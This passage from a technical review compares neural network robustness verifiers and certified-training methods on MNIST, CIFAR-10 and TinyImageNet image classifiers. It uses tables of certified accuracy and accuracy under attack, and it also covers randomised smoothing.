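| CIFAR-10 CNN-A, PGD | 8/255 | 46.9% | 30.6% | 3.8% | 18.0% |

The linear verifier could not prove the first network robust on any of the images, although the network was robust on at least 87.8% of them. That share is only 7.4 percentage points below the share on which the attack failed. For CNN-B the remaining gap was 31 points, and Dathathri and colleagues report that it widened further in preliminary tests on larger networks.

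The best-known CIFAR-10 result, a rise from 6% to 40%, is for the network with mixed training. An appendix lists exactly the same two figures, 5.8% and 39.6%, for a CNN-A trained only on PGD perturbations. At least the 39.6% is doubtful, because the appendix bases its semidefinite results on 100 images, which can only give whole percentages.

The linear baseline was also weaker than it needed to be. *Beta-CROWN* reports that plain CROWN, the fast method that replaces each ReLU with straight lines, verified 23.5% for the mixed CNN-A and 21.5% for CNN-B, in about half a second per image. A linear program that starts from the same limits on each unit can never prove less than CROWN, so the one that gave 5.8% and 2.2% probably started from looser limits. Compared with CROWN, the semidefinite method gained 16 points on the mixed CNN-A instead of 34. On MNIST at a radius of 0.3, CROWN proved only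 1.0%, so a weak baseline does not explain the semidefinite method's gain there.

Starting limits matter for semidefinite bounds too. On a fully connected MNIST network trained with PGD, Dathathri and colleagues certified 83.0% of images with limits from interval arithmetic and 91.2% with limits from CROWN. Accuracy under attack was 93.4%, so the better limits closed most of the gap without changing the relaxation. On ten examples from this network, their solver's bound was looser than an exact solver's by an average of 0.10, while the gap between the exact semidefinite bound and the worst point the attack found was 0.80. More computing time would therefore have helped much less than tighter constraints.

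These proofs took up to three hours per query (one image and one rival class) on a graphics card. *Beta-CROWN* gives a total of 5,400 hours for 200 images.

### The same networks under later verifiers

Later studies reused the trained weights, so we can track how verifiers have improved on the same networks. They used 200 test images, so each image counts for half a percentage point. The CIFAR-10 radius is 2/255. Most of the later figures come from *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025), which introduced the verifier BICCOS and reran several older ones with the same time limit.

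| Verifier | Year | Time limit per image | MNIST CNN-A, PGD, 0.3 | CIFAR-10 CNN-A, PGD | CIFAR-10 CNN-A, mixed | CIFAR-10 CNN-B, PGD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CROWN | 2018 | None (under 1 s) | 1.0% | 35.5% | 23.5% | 21.5% |
| Semidefinite | 2020 | About 3 h per rival class | 43.4% | 39.6% | 39.6% | 32.8% |
| PRIMA | 2021 | Not documented | 44.5% | 41.5% | 37.5% | 38.0% |
| β-CROWN | 2021 | 200 s | 71.0% | 45.5% | 42.5% | 47.5% |
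| MN-BaB | 2022 | 600 s | – | 42.5% | 35.0% | – |
| GCP-CROWN | 2022 | 200 s | 70.5% | 48.5% | 47.5% | 49.0% |
| BICCOS | 2025 | 200 s | 75.5% | 49.0% | 48.5% | 54.5% |
| Clip-and-Verify with BICCOS | 2025 | 200 s | 76.0% | 48.5% | 48.0% | 51.5% |
| Accuracy under attack | | | 76.5% | 50.0% | 53.0% | 65.0% |

PRIMA constrains several ReLUs jointly, and MN-BaB combines such constraints with branch and bound. GCP-CROWN takes extra constraints, called cuts, from a mixed-integer solver. BICCOS derives its cuts from branches it has already proved.

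BICCOS proved the PGD-trained CNN-A robust on 98 of the 200 CIFAR-10 images (49%), and 100 withstood the attack. The verifier therefore accounts for at most one of the 51 percentage points left unverified. For each of the other 100 images, the network either misclassifies the original image or has a known adversarial example. With CROWN, the verifier accounted for at least 13.5 points.

On 200 MNIST images, CROWN certified 1.0%, the default version of BICCOS certified 75.5%, and a simpler version of BICCOS certified 76.5%. The last figure closes the gap with accuracy under attack, so if those proofs are sound, it is the exact robust accuracy on these images.

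On CNN-B, BICCOS still left 21 of the 200 images with neither a proof nor a counterexample. In a more recent rerun by Zhou and colleagues for their work on Clip-and-Verify, BICCOS certified 51.0%, and their addition raised this to 51.5%. They may have used a simpler configuration, since the basic version of BICCOS certified 52.0% in the original tests and only the automatic version, which can add cuts from a mixed-integer solver, reached 54.5%. Software settings alone can therefore change certified accuracy by a few points.

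The attack figures are the same in 2021 and 2025. Either no verifier found a counterexample that the original attack had missed, or the later papers repeated the older numbers. In both cases, all the reported progress on these networks came from new proofs.

No verifier is best on every network. Venus2, which uses mixed-integer programming, certified 47.5% on the PGD-trained CNN-A, two points more than β-CROWN under the same time limit. On the MNIST network it certified 35.5%, half as much as β-CROWN. On another MNIST network, Maleki and colleagues combined a linear verifier, which certified 14% of the images, with a semidefinite one, which certified 22%. Together they certified 36%, so they apparently had no certified images in common.

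### Can a different verifier reverse the ranking?

Dathathri and colleagues' results on three fully connected MNIST networks show that a weak verifier may underestimate some networks' robustness more than others', which makes it less useful for comparing training methods. Two of the networks came from certified training, one based on linear bounds and the other on semidefinite bounds, and the third came from PGD training. All figures are for the same 500 images at a radius of 0.1.

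| Training | Attack accuracy | Certified, linear | Certified, semidefinite |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Based on linear bounds | 81.2% | 79.4% | 80.2% |
| Based on semidefinite bounds | 86.4% | 39.5% | 85.2% |
| PGD | 93.4% | 26.6% | 91.0% |

PGD training ranks last by a wide margin under the linear verifier and first under the semidefinite verifier. The semidefinite ranking is correct for these images, because the 91.0% proved for the PGD-trained network is higher than either of the other networks' accuracy under attack. The PGD-trained network has three hidden layers and the other two have one, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method. It does show that a verifier can be biased towards networks trained with bounds similar to its own. Maleki and colleagues call this a misalignment between training and verification.

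The CIFAR-10 networks provide a comparison within one architecture. Dathathri and colleagues trained CNN-A at a radius of 4.4/255 with pure PGD training and with mixed training. At a certification radius of 2/255, the results were:

| Verifier | PGD training | Mixed training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CROWN | 41.5% | 38.0% |
| Semidefinite | 40.0% | 47.8% |
| PRIMA | 45.0% | 48.5% |
| β-CROWN | 46.5% | 51.0% |
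| GCP-CROWN | 48.0% | 54.5% |
| BICCOS | 48.5% | 56.0% |
| Accuracy under attack | 49.5% | 57.5% |

The verified share is 3.5 points higher for pure PGD training under CROWN, but 7.5 points higher for mixed training under BICCOS. BICCOS, the stronger verifier, again gives the correct ranking, because the 56.0% it verifies for mixed training is more than the 49.5% that PGD training could reach at best. Mixed training also had the higher clean accuracy, at 67.8% against 56.4%, so a developer who relied on CROWN would have chosen the network that was worse on both measures.

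Weak verifiers also exaggerate the benefit of training at a larger radius. For CNN-B, raising the PGD training radius from 2.2/255 to 4.4/255 increased the share certified by CROWN from 21.5% to 43.5%. The share certified by BICCOS rose only from 54.5% to 62.0%, and accuracy under attack fell slightly, from 65.0% to 63.5%. These figures put the true effect on these images between a loss of 3 points and a gain of 9. Training at the larger radius made the network easier to verify, but may not have made it more robust at 2/255.

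The advantage of adversarial training over standard training depends much less on the verifier. Dathathri and colleagues tested two MNIST networks, each with two hidden layers of 100 units. The standard network's accuracy under attack was 46.6% at a radius of 0.05, so no verifier could certify it on more than 46.6% of inputs at 0.1. The semidefinite verifier certified the adversarially trained network on 79.2% of inputs at 0.1, so that network was more robust by at least 32 points. The linear verifier also certified more inputs for the adversarially trained network, 33.2% at 0.1 compared with 1.8% at 0.05 for the standard network.

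That agrees with the results for Bosman and colleagues' fully connected MNIST networks, where the ranges for standard and adversarial training did not overlap. None of the verifier sequences above include FGSM training. Its verified share often differs from that of PGD training by only a few points, so changing the verifier could easily reverse their order.

Li and colleagues benchmarked more than 20 methods of verification and robust training. They conclude that complete verifiers can certify high robustness for small networks with strong adversarial training, while most incomplete verifiers cannot. They recommend complete verification for comparing strongly trained networks that are small enough. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen (2025) likewise warn in *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* that incomplete verification can lead to wrong conclusions about which of two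 networks is more robust.

A complete verifier has that advantage only when it finishes. For the adversarially trained network with two layers of 100 units, Dathathri and colleagues quote an earlier result in which mixed-integer programming certified 34.4% of inputs, less than half the share their incomplete verifier certified.

### Euclidean perturbations change the order of the verifiers

The ranking of verifiers also depends on how the attacker's changes are measured. So far, the limit has applied to each pixel separately, which makes the set of allowed inputs a box. Limiting the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation instead makes it a ball. Verifiers such as β-CROWN relax each layer of ReLUs over a box that encloses the ball. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, the corners of such a box are about 55 times as far from the centre as the surface of the ball.

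*SDP-CROWN* (2025) uses semidefinite relaxation to take the shape of the ball into account, while keeping most of the speed of bound propagation. On a CNN-B network with a Euclidean radius of 24/255, 59.5% of the images withstood an attack. The certified accuracies were:

| Verifier | Certified accuracy | Average time per image |
| --- | --- | --- |
| α-CROWN | 0% | 8.7 s |
| β-CROWN | 3% | 193 s |
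| BICCOS | 3% | 302 s |
| Product of the layers' largest stretch factors | 33% | 0.3 s (total) |
| SDP-CROWN | 49.5% | 16 s |

BICCOS, the strongest verifier on most of the earlier networks, certified only a small fraction of the number of inputs that a crude formula could certify in under a second. The comparison favours the formula, because *SDP-CROWN* retrained every network to keep its overall stretch factor small. These figures are not comparable with those in the earlier table, which come from different weights and a different kind of perturbation.

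*Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (November 2026) has since improved on SDP-CROWN by 2 to 11.5 points on every network it tested, using a similar amount of computation. Combined with branch and bound, its method certified more than three times as many images as β-CROWN or BICCOS on two adversarially trained CNN-A networks.

### Which networks are still out of reach?

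CNN-A and CNN-B are tiny by current standards. According to Li and colleagues, complete verifiers scale to networks for CIFAR-10, and the faster linear methods work on networks for TinyImageNet. Only randomised smoothing scales to ImageNet. It adds random noise to many copies of an image and certifies the combined prediction, with a small probability of error. The certificate applies to this smoothed classifier, not the original network.

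The number of weights in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. Zhou and colleagues tested sets of 200 queries from the verification competition on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, where the larger networks have between 14.4 and 31.6 million weights. On CIFAR-100, their best verifier proved 131 queries and another 32 had known counterexamples, which left 37 unresolved. On TinyImageNet, it proved 144 and another 43 had known counterexamples, which left 13 unresolved. They also tested a vision transformer with only about 76,000 weights. The verifier proved only 61% of its queries, even though none had a known counterexample.

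In the worst case, each unstable ReLU doubles the number of cases a complete verifier must check. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen made complete verification 2.3 times as fast on average by checking similar images together. At worst-case growth, that speedup lets a verifier handle about one more unstable ReLU in the same time, and a thousandfold speedup would allow about ten more. Most searches end long before the worst case, but this doubling explains why tighter bounds have contributed so much.

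The time spent on each case also matters. Zhou and colleagues describe a network with hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 units, where 800 to 1,600 units are unstable. Recomputing all the limits can take 10 seconds per case, so a verifier with a 200-second limit would get through about 20 cases. Zhou and colleagues cut this to 0.3 seconds by reusing linear bounds from earlier steps, which would let the verifier get through more than 600.

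The annual competition compares verifiers on common hardware. Its 2025 edition used 16 regular and nine extended benchmarks, according to Kaulen and colleagues, and these were diverse, so an overall score does not measure progress on PGD-trained image classifiers. The organisers run every tool, but the teams supply the settings, as Ladner and colleagues describe for 2026. In 2025, the teams had to fix their settings before the organisers published the final test sets. A researcher who runs one of these verifiers with default settings on an unfamiliar network may certify fewer inputs than the team that entered it would.

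A certified accuracy near zero on a large PGD-trained network is weak evidence about its robustness. In 2020, the linear verification results for the PGD-trained CNN-A on MNIST were similar to those Mao and colleagues reported for their seven-layer MNIST network. A better verifier then proved CNN-A robust on most of the inputs where it had appeared robust.

That precedent may not hold for larger networks. On the binarized networks of Jia and Rinard, much of the gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack came from adversarial examples that the attack had missed. Until a verifier can determine whether a large PGD-trained network is robust on most images, the network's true robust accuracy could lie almost anywhere between those two figures.

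## What is gained when training is designed for the certificate?

FGSM and PGD training do not optimize for verification, so any increase in the share of inputs a verifier can certify is a by-product. Certified training includes verification in the objective. For every training image, it computes a lower bound on the margin over the whole perturbation region and adjusts the weights to raise that bound.

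### Training on interval bounds

The simplest version, interval-bound training, computes its bounds with interval arithmetic, the verification method that needs the least computation. In the cross-entropy loss, it replaces the real score differences with lower bounds on the correct class's lead over each other class. Every step of the calculation has a gradient, so the usual training algorithm can reduce this loss. Deshmukh and colleagues report that it takes about twice as long as standard training.

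The two-unit network used earlier to explain verifiers has a margin of 0.3 + ReLU(2x) − ReLU(x), which is at least 0.3, but its interval lower bound is −0.7. Its true worst-case loss is log(1 + e^(−0.3)) = 0.554, while its interval loss is log(1 + e^0.7) = 1.103. The equivalent network 0.3 + ReLU(x) has an interval loss of 0.554, so interval training favours it. Many useful functions have no equivalent network with a tight interval bound, so the interval loss can fall only if the function changes, which reduces accuracy.

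Training for the certificate greatly reduces clean accuracy. Mao and colleagues used a seven-layer convolutional network, CNN7, throughout *CTBENCH*. On CIFAR-10, its clean accuracy was 91.27% after standard training, 67.49% after interval-bound training at 2/255 and 48.51% at 8/255.

The interval loss of an untrained deep network can be enormous, so the perturbation radius has to be increased gradually during training. A typical recipe for 2/255 trains for one epoch on clean images, raises the radius from zero to 2/255 over the next 80 epochs, and then continues for about 80 more. Researchers also start from smaller random weights, as Shi and colleagues proposed, to keep the first bounds manageable.

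Surprisingly, methods that train with a tighter relaxation have usually ended with lower certified accuracy. According to work cited by Mao and colleagues, this is because a tighter relaxation makes the loss surface less smooth and more sensitive to small changes in the weights.

### Joining an attack with a bound

The true worst-case loss is at least the loss at an attacked image and at most the interval loss. Fan and Li (2021), in *Adversarial Training and Provable Robustness*, proposed reducing both of these bounds at once. Their method computes the attack loss using FGSM with a random start, then compares the gradients of the two losses to find an update that should reduce both. If the gradients conflict, it prioritizes one loss and removes the part of its gradient that would increase the other.

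Fan and Li also warn against judging a network by the gap between its attack accuracy and its certified accuracy. A ReLU network with only positive weights has no gap, because nothing in it cancels, but it would be a poor classifier.

Later hybrids control the balance between adversarial and interval-bound training with a single number. SABR runs a PGD attack, then draws a small box around the point it reaches, with radius λε for some λ between 0 and 1. If the box would extend beyond the permitted region, SABR shifts it inwards. It then computes the interval loss for that box only. With λ = 0 this is ordinary adversarial training, and with λ = 1 it is interval-bound training.

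MTL-IBP keeps the full box and takes a weighted sum:

loss = (1 − α) · (attack loss) + α · (interval loss)

In the two-unit example, suppose the attack ends at x = 0, where the margin is 0.3. With λ = 0.1, SABR uses the interval from −0.1 to 0.1, which gives a bound of 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2.

| Training loss | Calculation | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attack only | log(1 + e^(−0.3)) | 0.554 |
| SABR, λ = 0.1 | log(1 + e^(−0.2)) | 0.598 |
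| MTL-IBP, α = 0.1 | 0.9 × 0.554 + 0.1 × 1.103 | 0.609 |
| Interval only | log(1 + e^0.7) | 1.103 |

Neither hybrid loss is guaranteed to be an upper bound on the worst-case loss. SABR ignores perturbations outside the small box, and the attack used in MTL-IBP can miss the worst perturbation. A low training loss therefore does not prove that a network is robust, so the certificates come from a complete verifier run after training.

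The best settings depend strongly on the radius. For CIFAR-10, *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* uses λ = 0.01 for SABR and α = 0.004 for MTL-IBP at 2/255, but λ = 0.7 and α = 0.5 at 8/255. Even an α of 0.004 can matter, because the interval loss it multiplies can be in the millions for an adversarially trained network.

The same study also uses a different attack at each perturbation radius. At 2/255, it runs eight PGD steps over a radius 2.1 times as large. At 8/255, it takes a single step from a random start, long enough to push every pixel to the edge of its range. Training with such a step alone risks catastrophic overfitting, but combining it with the interval loss produced networks with about 35% certified accuracy.

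### Learning from an adversarially trained teacher

Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, replace the attack loss with a comparison between two networks. The teacher is a network of the same architecture that has already been through adversarial training, and its weights stay fixed. The student is the network to be certified. Their method, AD-CERT, uses the loss

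(1 − α) · KL(teacher on the clean image ‖ student on the attacked image) + α · (interval loss of the student)

The KL divergence is zero when two sets of class probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. The attack targets the student, so the student learns to produce the same output on a perturbed image as the teacher produces on the clean one.

With ordinary labels, the attack loss keeps falling as the correct class's lead grows, so no finite lead minimizes it. With a teacher, the target is finite. If the teacher gives a picture a 70% probability of being a cat and 20% of being a dog, the student's loss is lowest when cat leads dog by log(0.7/0.2), or about 1.25. Melis and colleagues suggest that the finite target makes the attack half of the loss smoother, though they did not measure smoothness directly.

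The attacked images are essential. When Melis and colleagues dropped the interval loss and trained a student to match its teacher on clean images only, the student's accuracy under attack at 2/255 was 30.72%, compared with the teacher's 72.41%. Training the student to match the teacher on attacked images raised this to 73.62%.

CC-Dist, the method in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, also uses a PGD-trained teacher, but it trains the student to match the inputs to the teacher's last layer instead of the teacher's final probabilities.

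### Results on one architecture

The next table compares these methods for CNN7 networks on CIFAR-10. The figures for the first PGD network, interval-bound training, SABR and MTL-IBP come from Mao and colleagues, and those for AD-CERT come from Melis and colleagues. The second PGD network, which is the teacher for CC-Dist, was trained with ten attack steps and ℓ1 regularisation, and its certified accuracy was measured on the first 500 test images.

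| Training | Clean, 2/255 | Attack, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Clean, 8/255 | Attack, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PGD | 88.67% | 72.41% | about 0 | 78.71% | 35.93% | about 0 |
| PGD (CC-Dist teacher) | 88.23% | 73.26% | 1.2% | 78.16% | 41.62% | 0.0% |
| Interval-bound | 67.49% | 56.10% | 55.99% | 48.51% | 35.48% | 35.28% |
| SABR | 77.86% | 65.56% | 63.61% | 52.71% | 36.11% | 35.34% |
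| MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 67.69% | 64.41% | 54.28% | 36.02% | 35.41% |
| AD-CERT | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
| CC-Dist | 81.55% | 70.71% | 64.60% | 55.13% | 36.80% | 35.52% |

With 600 seconds per image, the verifier proved 6 of 500 images robust at 2/255 after PGD training, which puts certified accuracy between about 0.4% and 2.6%. This estimate is much firmer than one based on the ten images after which Mao and colleagues stopped, so the near-zero result was not due to their small sample.

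On TinyImageNet, the larger sample changes the conclusion. At 1/255, the PGD-trained teacher for CC-Dist had a certified accuracy of 17.4% on the first 500 images, about half its 34.17% accuracy under attack. Mao and colleagues had tested ten images and found no proofs, which would happen about 15% of the time if the true share were 17.4%. This teacher was also trained with five times as much ℓ1 regularisation as the CIFAR-10 teacher for 2/255. Xiao and colleagues found that ℓ1 regularisation made a small MNIST network far easier to verify, and it may have done the same here.

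At 2/255, AD-CERT had 9.5 points lower clean accuracy and 4 points lower accuracy under attack than PGD training, but it raised certified accuracy from about 1% to 65%. This increase in what a verifier can prove does not show that the network became more robust, because the true robust accuracy of the PGD-trained network could be as high as 72.41%. Interval-bound training is worse than the hybrids at this radius whichever verifier is used, because its accuracy under attack is 56.10%, below the 63% to 65% certified accuracy that the hybrids have already reached.

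The loss of clean accuracy is much larger at 8/255, where AD-CERT scores 25 points below the first PGD network. Its certified accuracy is almost the same as that network's accuracy under attack, so AD-CERT can be at most 0.1 points less robust than that network and may be far more robust. The second PGD network, trained with a better recipe, reached 41.62% under attack, so it is less clear that AD-CERT is as robust as that one.

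On MNIST at a radius of 0.3, the hybrid student is more robust than its teacher. Melis and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 93.98% for the student, compared with 93.83% accuracy under attack for the teacher. The lead is only 15 images in 10,000, but the student's clean accuracy is less than 0.6 points lower.

The advantage of certified training over PGD training also depends on the architecture. CNN7 is hard to verify after PGD training, but smaller networks are easier. On the CNN-B that Dathathri and colleagues trained with PGD at 4.4/255, BICCOS certified 62.0% of 200 images at 2/255. The sampling error is nearly 7 points, so this result is not clearly below the 65% of the best hybrids. Someone who can use a small network and a strong verifier may gain much less from certified training than the table suggests.

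### The cost in computing time

*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* also gives running times on one graphics card. CC-IBP, a method related to MTL-IBP, averages the margins from the attack and the interval bound before computing the loss. Training it at 2/255 took about 4.4 hours, seven times as long as the 37 minutes for the PGD-trained teacher, mostly because it ran for 160 epochs instead of 30.

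Faster verification more than makes up for the difference. The same study estimates that checking all 10,000 test images takes about 20 hours for the CC-IBP network at 2/255 and 1.7 hours at 8/255. For the PGD-trained teacher, about 7,300 images withstand the attack at 2/255. If the verifier used its full 600 seconds on each, it would take 50 days and prove almost none of them robust.

### Does interval training fail on CIFAR-10?

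Deshmukh and colleagues found that their interval-trained CIFAR-10 network could be certified on no more inputs than their standard one, and they attribute this to the dataset. CIFAR-10 images have about four times as many input values as MNIST images, which they say makes the interval bounds too wide to be useful.

The results on CNN7 contradict that explanation. With interval-bound training, the network was certified robust on 55.99% of all test images at 2/255, or 83% of those it classified correctly. Having more input values does not in itself prevent certification either. TinyImageNet images have four times as many input values as CIFAR-10 images, and interval-bound training still reached 19.82% certified accuracy on them at 1/255, with 26.77% clean accuracy.

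Deshmukh and colleagues support their explanation with a formula in which the width of the bounds grows with the number of inputs, the radius and the size of the weights in every layer. But training sets the weights, and interval-bound training succeeds when it makes them small enough, or arranges their signs well enough, to offset the other factors.

Their training set-up is a more likely cause. They raised the weight of the interval loss gradually from 0 to 0.5, but they don't mention increasing the radius gradually or using a special initialisation. Their network also applies the same layers several times, and the intervals can widen at each pass. The comparison was also uneven because the interval-trained network was trained at 2/255 and the PGD-trained one at 8/255. The final weight of 0.5 is probably not the cause, because Kaulen and colleagues found that interval-bound training often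 does better when the clean loss keeps a substantial weight.

Deshmukh and colleagues restrict their results to this recursive architecture in their discussion of limitations, and their observation that PGD training worked better holds there. But their general advice to prefer PGD training on complex datasets is not sound, since PGD training gives a certified accuracy of about 1% on CNN7.

### Comparing whole trade-off curves

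Every method in the table has settings that trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy, and most papers report results for one setting per method. If one network has 2 points more clean accuracy and another has 1 point more certified accuracy, neither is better in general. The ranking may only reflect the balance each team aimed for.

Kaulen and colleagues compared Pareto fronts instead. A Pareto front is the set of results that no other result beats on one measure without losing on the other. They searched automatically over all the training settings, with three runs of 100 trials for each method and radius. Complete verification of every trial would have been far too slow, so they used faster incomplete verifiers during the search and then used α,β-CROWN to check the best configurations.

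The next table compares selected points from their fronts on CIFAR-10 with Mao and colleagues' results for the same methods. CROWN-IBP is an older certified training method that uses interval bounds for the hidden layers and a linear relaxation for the output. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy.

| Training | CTBENCH, 2/255 | Retuned, 2/255 | CTBENCH, 8/255 | Retuned, 8/255 |
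| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Interval-bound | 67.49 / 55.99 | 69.18 / 55.99 | 48.51 / 35.28 | 50.98 / 35.35 |
| CROWN-IBP | 67.60 / 57.11 | 76.33 / 60.94 | 48.25 / 32.59 | 52.47 / 34.41 |
| SABR | 77.86 / 63.61 | 80.15 / 64.44 | 52.71 / 35.34 | 56.06 / 34.26 |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82 / 64.41 | 79.87 / 64.54 | 54.28 / 35.41 | 54.18 / 35.27 |

Much of the apparent progress at radius 2/255 came from poor tuning of the older methods. With better tuning, SABR's lead over CROWN-IBP shrank from 10 points to 4 in clean accuracy and from 6.5 points to 3.5 in certified accuracy. Plain interval-bound training gained little from tuning and remains well behind, so combining an attack with the bound does improve results at this radius.

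At 2/255, SABR generally does best when clean accuracy is high, and one of its configurations reached 81.96% clean and 64.11% certified accuracy. MTL-IBP has the highest certified accuracy, by a small margin. The difference between the methods is clearer on TinyImageNet at 1/255, where the listed results include 42.10% clean and 27.42% certified accuracy for SABR, and 39.75% clean and 30.67% certified accuracy for MTL-IBP.

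At 8/255, all four methods reach similar certified accuracies, with most differences around a percentage point or less, so their order is uncertain. Kaulen and colleagues describe interval-bound training and CROWN-IBP as strongest where clean accuracy is high, and SABR and MTL-IBP as strongest where certified accuracy is high. The points listed in their appendix do not fit this well, since interval-bound training has the highest certified accuracy there and SABR has the highest clean accuracy.

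The original interval-training paper, *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018), reported a verified error of 67.96% at 8/255, or a certified accuracy of 32.04%. Fan and Li reached 33.43%, and AD-CERT reached 35.84%. Certified accuracy therefore rose by less than 4 points in eight years, though the architectures were not all the same. SortNet, whose architecture limits how fast its outputs can change, reached 40.39%, so the barrier may lie in ReLU networks rather than the dataset.

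The retuned results also weaken the case for AD-CERT. Melis and colleagues report the highest certified accuracy among ReLU networks on all five of their benchmarks, including 28.19% on TinyImageNet. The retuned MTL-IBP's certified accuracy there is 2.5 points higher, with almost the same clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, AD-CERT's certified accuracy is about half a point higher than the retuned MTL-IBP's at both radii, but its clean accuracy is lower. Kaulen and colleagues treat differences of up to half a point as noise, because repeated training runs varied by about that much.

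Differences between implementations can be larger than differences between methods. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* reports an average certified accuracy of 64.43% for CC-Dist at 2/255 over six runs, with a 95% interval of ±0.24 points. When Melis and colleagues trained CC-Dist in their own software with a different teacher, they measured 59.80%, compared with 65.20% for an AD-CERT network trained in the same way. AD-CERT's lead was 5.4 points over their CC-Dist network, but less than a point over the original CC-Dist result.

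Almost all these figures are slightly higher than they would be on new images, because researchers commonly choose their settings using the test set. Kaulen and colleagues repeated their CIFAR-10 search with a separate validation set, and the fronts were worse for every method at 2/255. Part of the drop may have come from setting aside a fifth of the training images for validation. The proofs for individual test images are valid either way.

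### Certificates from random noise

Randomised smoothing avoids the difficulty of analysing a network's weights. It turns a base network into a new classifier that returns whichever class the base network would choose most often if Gaussian noise were added to the image. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, p₁ the probability of the most common class and p₂ that of the runner-up. According to the theorem that Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, rely on, no perturbation with a Euclidean length below

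R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

can change the smoothed classifier's answer. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.9 becomes 1.28. With σ = 0.25, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, the radius is 0.32. If p₁ rises to 0.99 and p₂ falls to 0.01, it is 0.58. More noise also increases the radius for the same probabilities, but it makes the images harder to classify.

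Nobody can compute these probabilities exactly for a deep network, so the program estimates them from many noisy copies of the image and allows for sampling error. The method only needs to run the base network, so it works for any architecture. Salman and colleagues used a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer one on ImageNet, and capped the chance of a false certificate at 0.1% per image.

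Before their work, the usual approach was to train the base network on noisy images. Salman and colleagues added adversarial training, but with an attack on the smoothed classifier:

1. Draw between one and eight samples of noise for a training image.
2. Add the same samples to the current attacked image and average the base network's probability for the correct class.
3. Use PGD or a similar method to move the attacked image in the direction that lowers this average, for up to ten steps.
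4. Train the base network on the noisy copies of the final attacked image.

The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at several Euclidean radii. Each figure is for the network that did best at that radius, so figures in the same row may come from different networks.

| Training of the base network | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Noise only | 61% | 43% | 22% | 7% |
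| Noise and attacks on the smoothed classifier | 73% | 58% | 38% | 18% |

The certification procedure was the same in both rows, so the 15-point gain at a radius of 0.5 comes from the training. The new classifiers are also more robust, not just easier to certify. Salman and colleagues attacked the earlier smoothed classifiers and measured a lower accuracy than the new classifiers' certified accuracy.

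Ordinary adversarial training of the base network, followed by smoothing, led to noticeably lower certified accuracy at every radius than training against attacks on the smoothed network. The certificate depends on how well the base network classifies images under heavy noise, and a network that resists small worst-case changes does not necessarily do this well.

### From Euclidean length to a limit per pixel

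A Euclidean certificate also covers perturbations with a limit on each pixel. If each of d input values changes by at most ε, the total length is at most

√(ε² + ε² + … + ε²) = ε√d

For CIFAR-10, d is 3,072 and √d is about 55.4. With ε = 2/255, the perturbation's Euclidean length is at most 0.435, so a certificate for a Euclidean radius of 0.435 also proves robustness to changes of up to 2/255 per pixel.

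Salman and colleagues used this route to reach a certified accuracy of 68.2% at 2/255, with a clean accuracy of 86.2%. Both figures are higher than those of any hybrid on CNN7, although the result is seven years old. The comparison favours smoothing in several ways. The base network was much larger, and this was the best of the study's models, some of which used extra training images. The certificates also hold only with high probability, and each prediction requires many runs of the network.

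Converting a Euclidean certificate into a per-pixel one loses more certified accuracy at larger radii. Covering a per-pixel limit of 8/255 requires a Euclidean radius of 1.74. Salman and colleagues certified 24% of images at 1.75, or 25% with extra training data, while the hybrids certify about 35% at 8/255. The Euclidean certificate must also hold against large changes concentrated in a few pixels, which the per-pixel limit does not allow.

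Later smoothing methods may have improved on these figures. In 2026, *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* still describes smoothing as most effective for Euclidean perturbations. For deterministic proofs that limit the change to each pixel, the highest certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 in the studies compared here are 65.20% at 2/255 (AD-CERT, in the direct comparison with CC-Dist) and 40.39% at 8/255 (SortNet).
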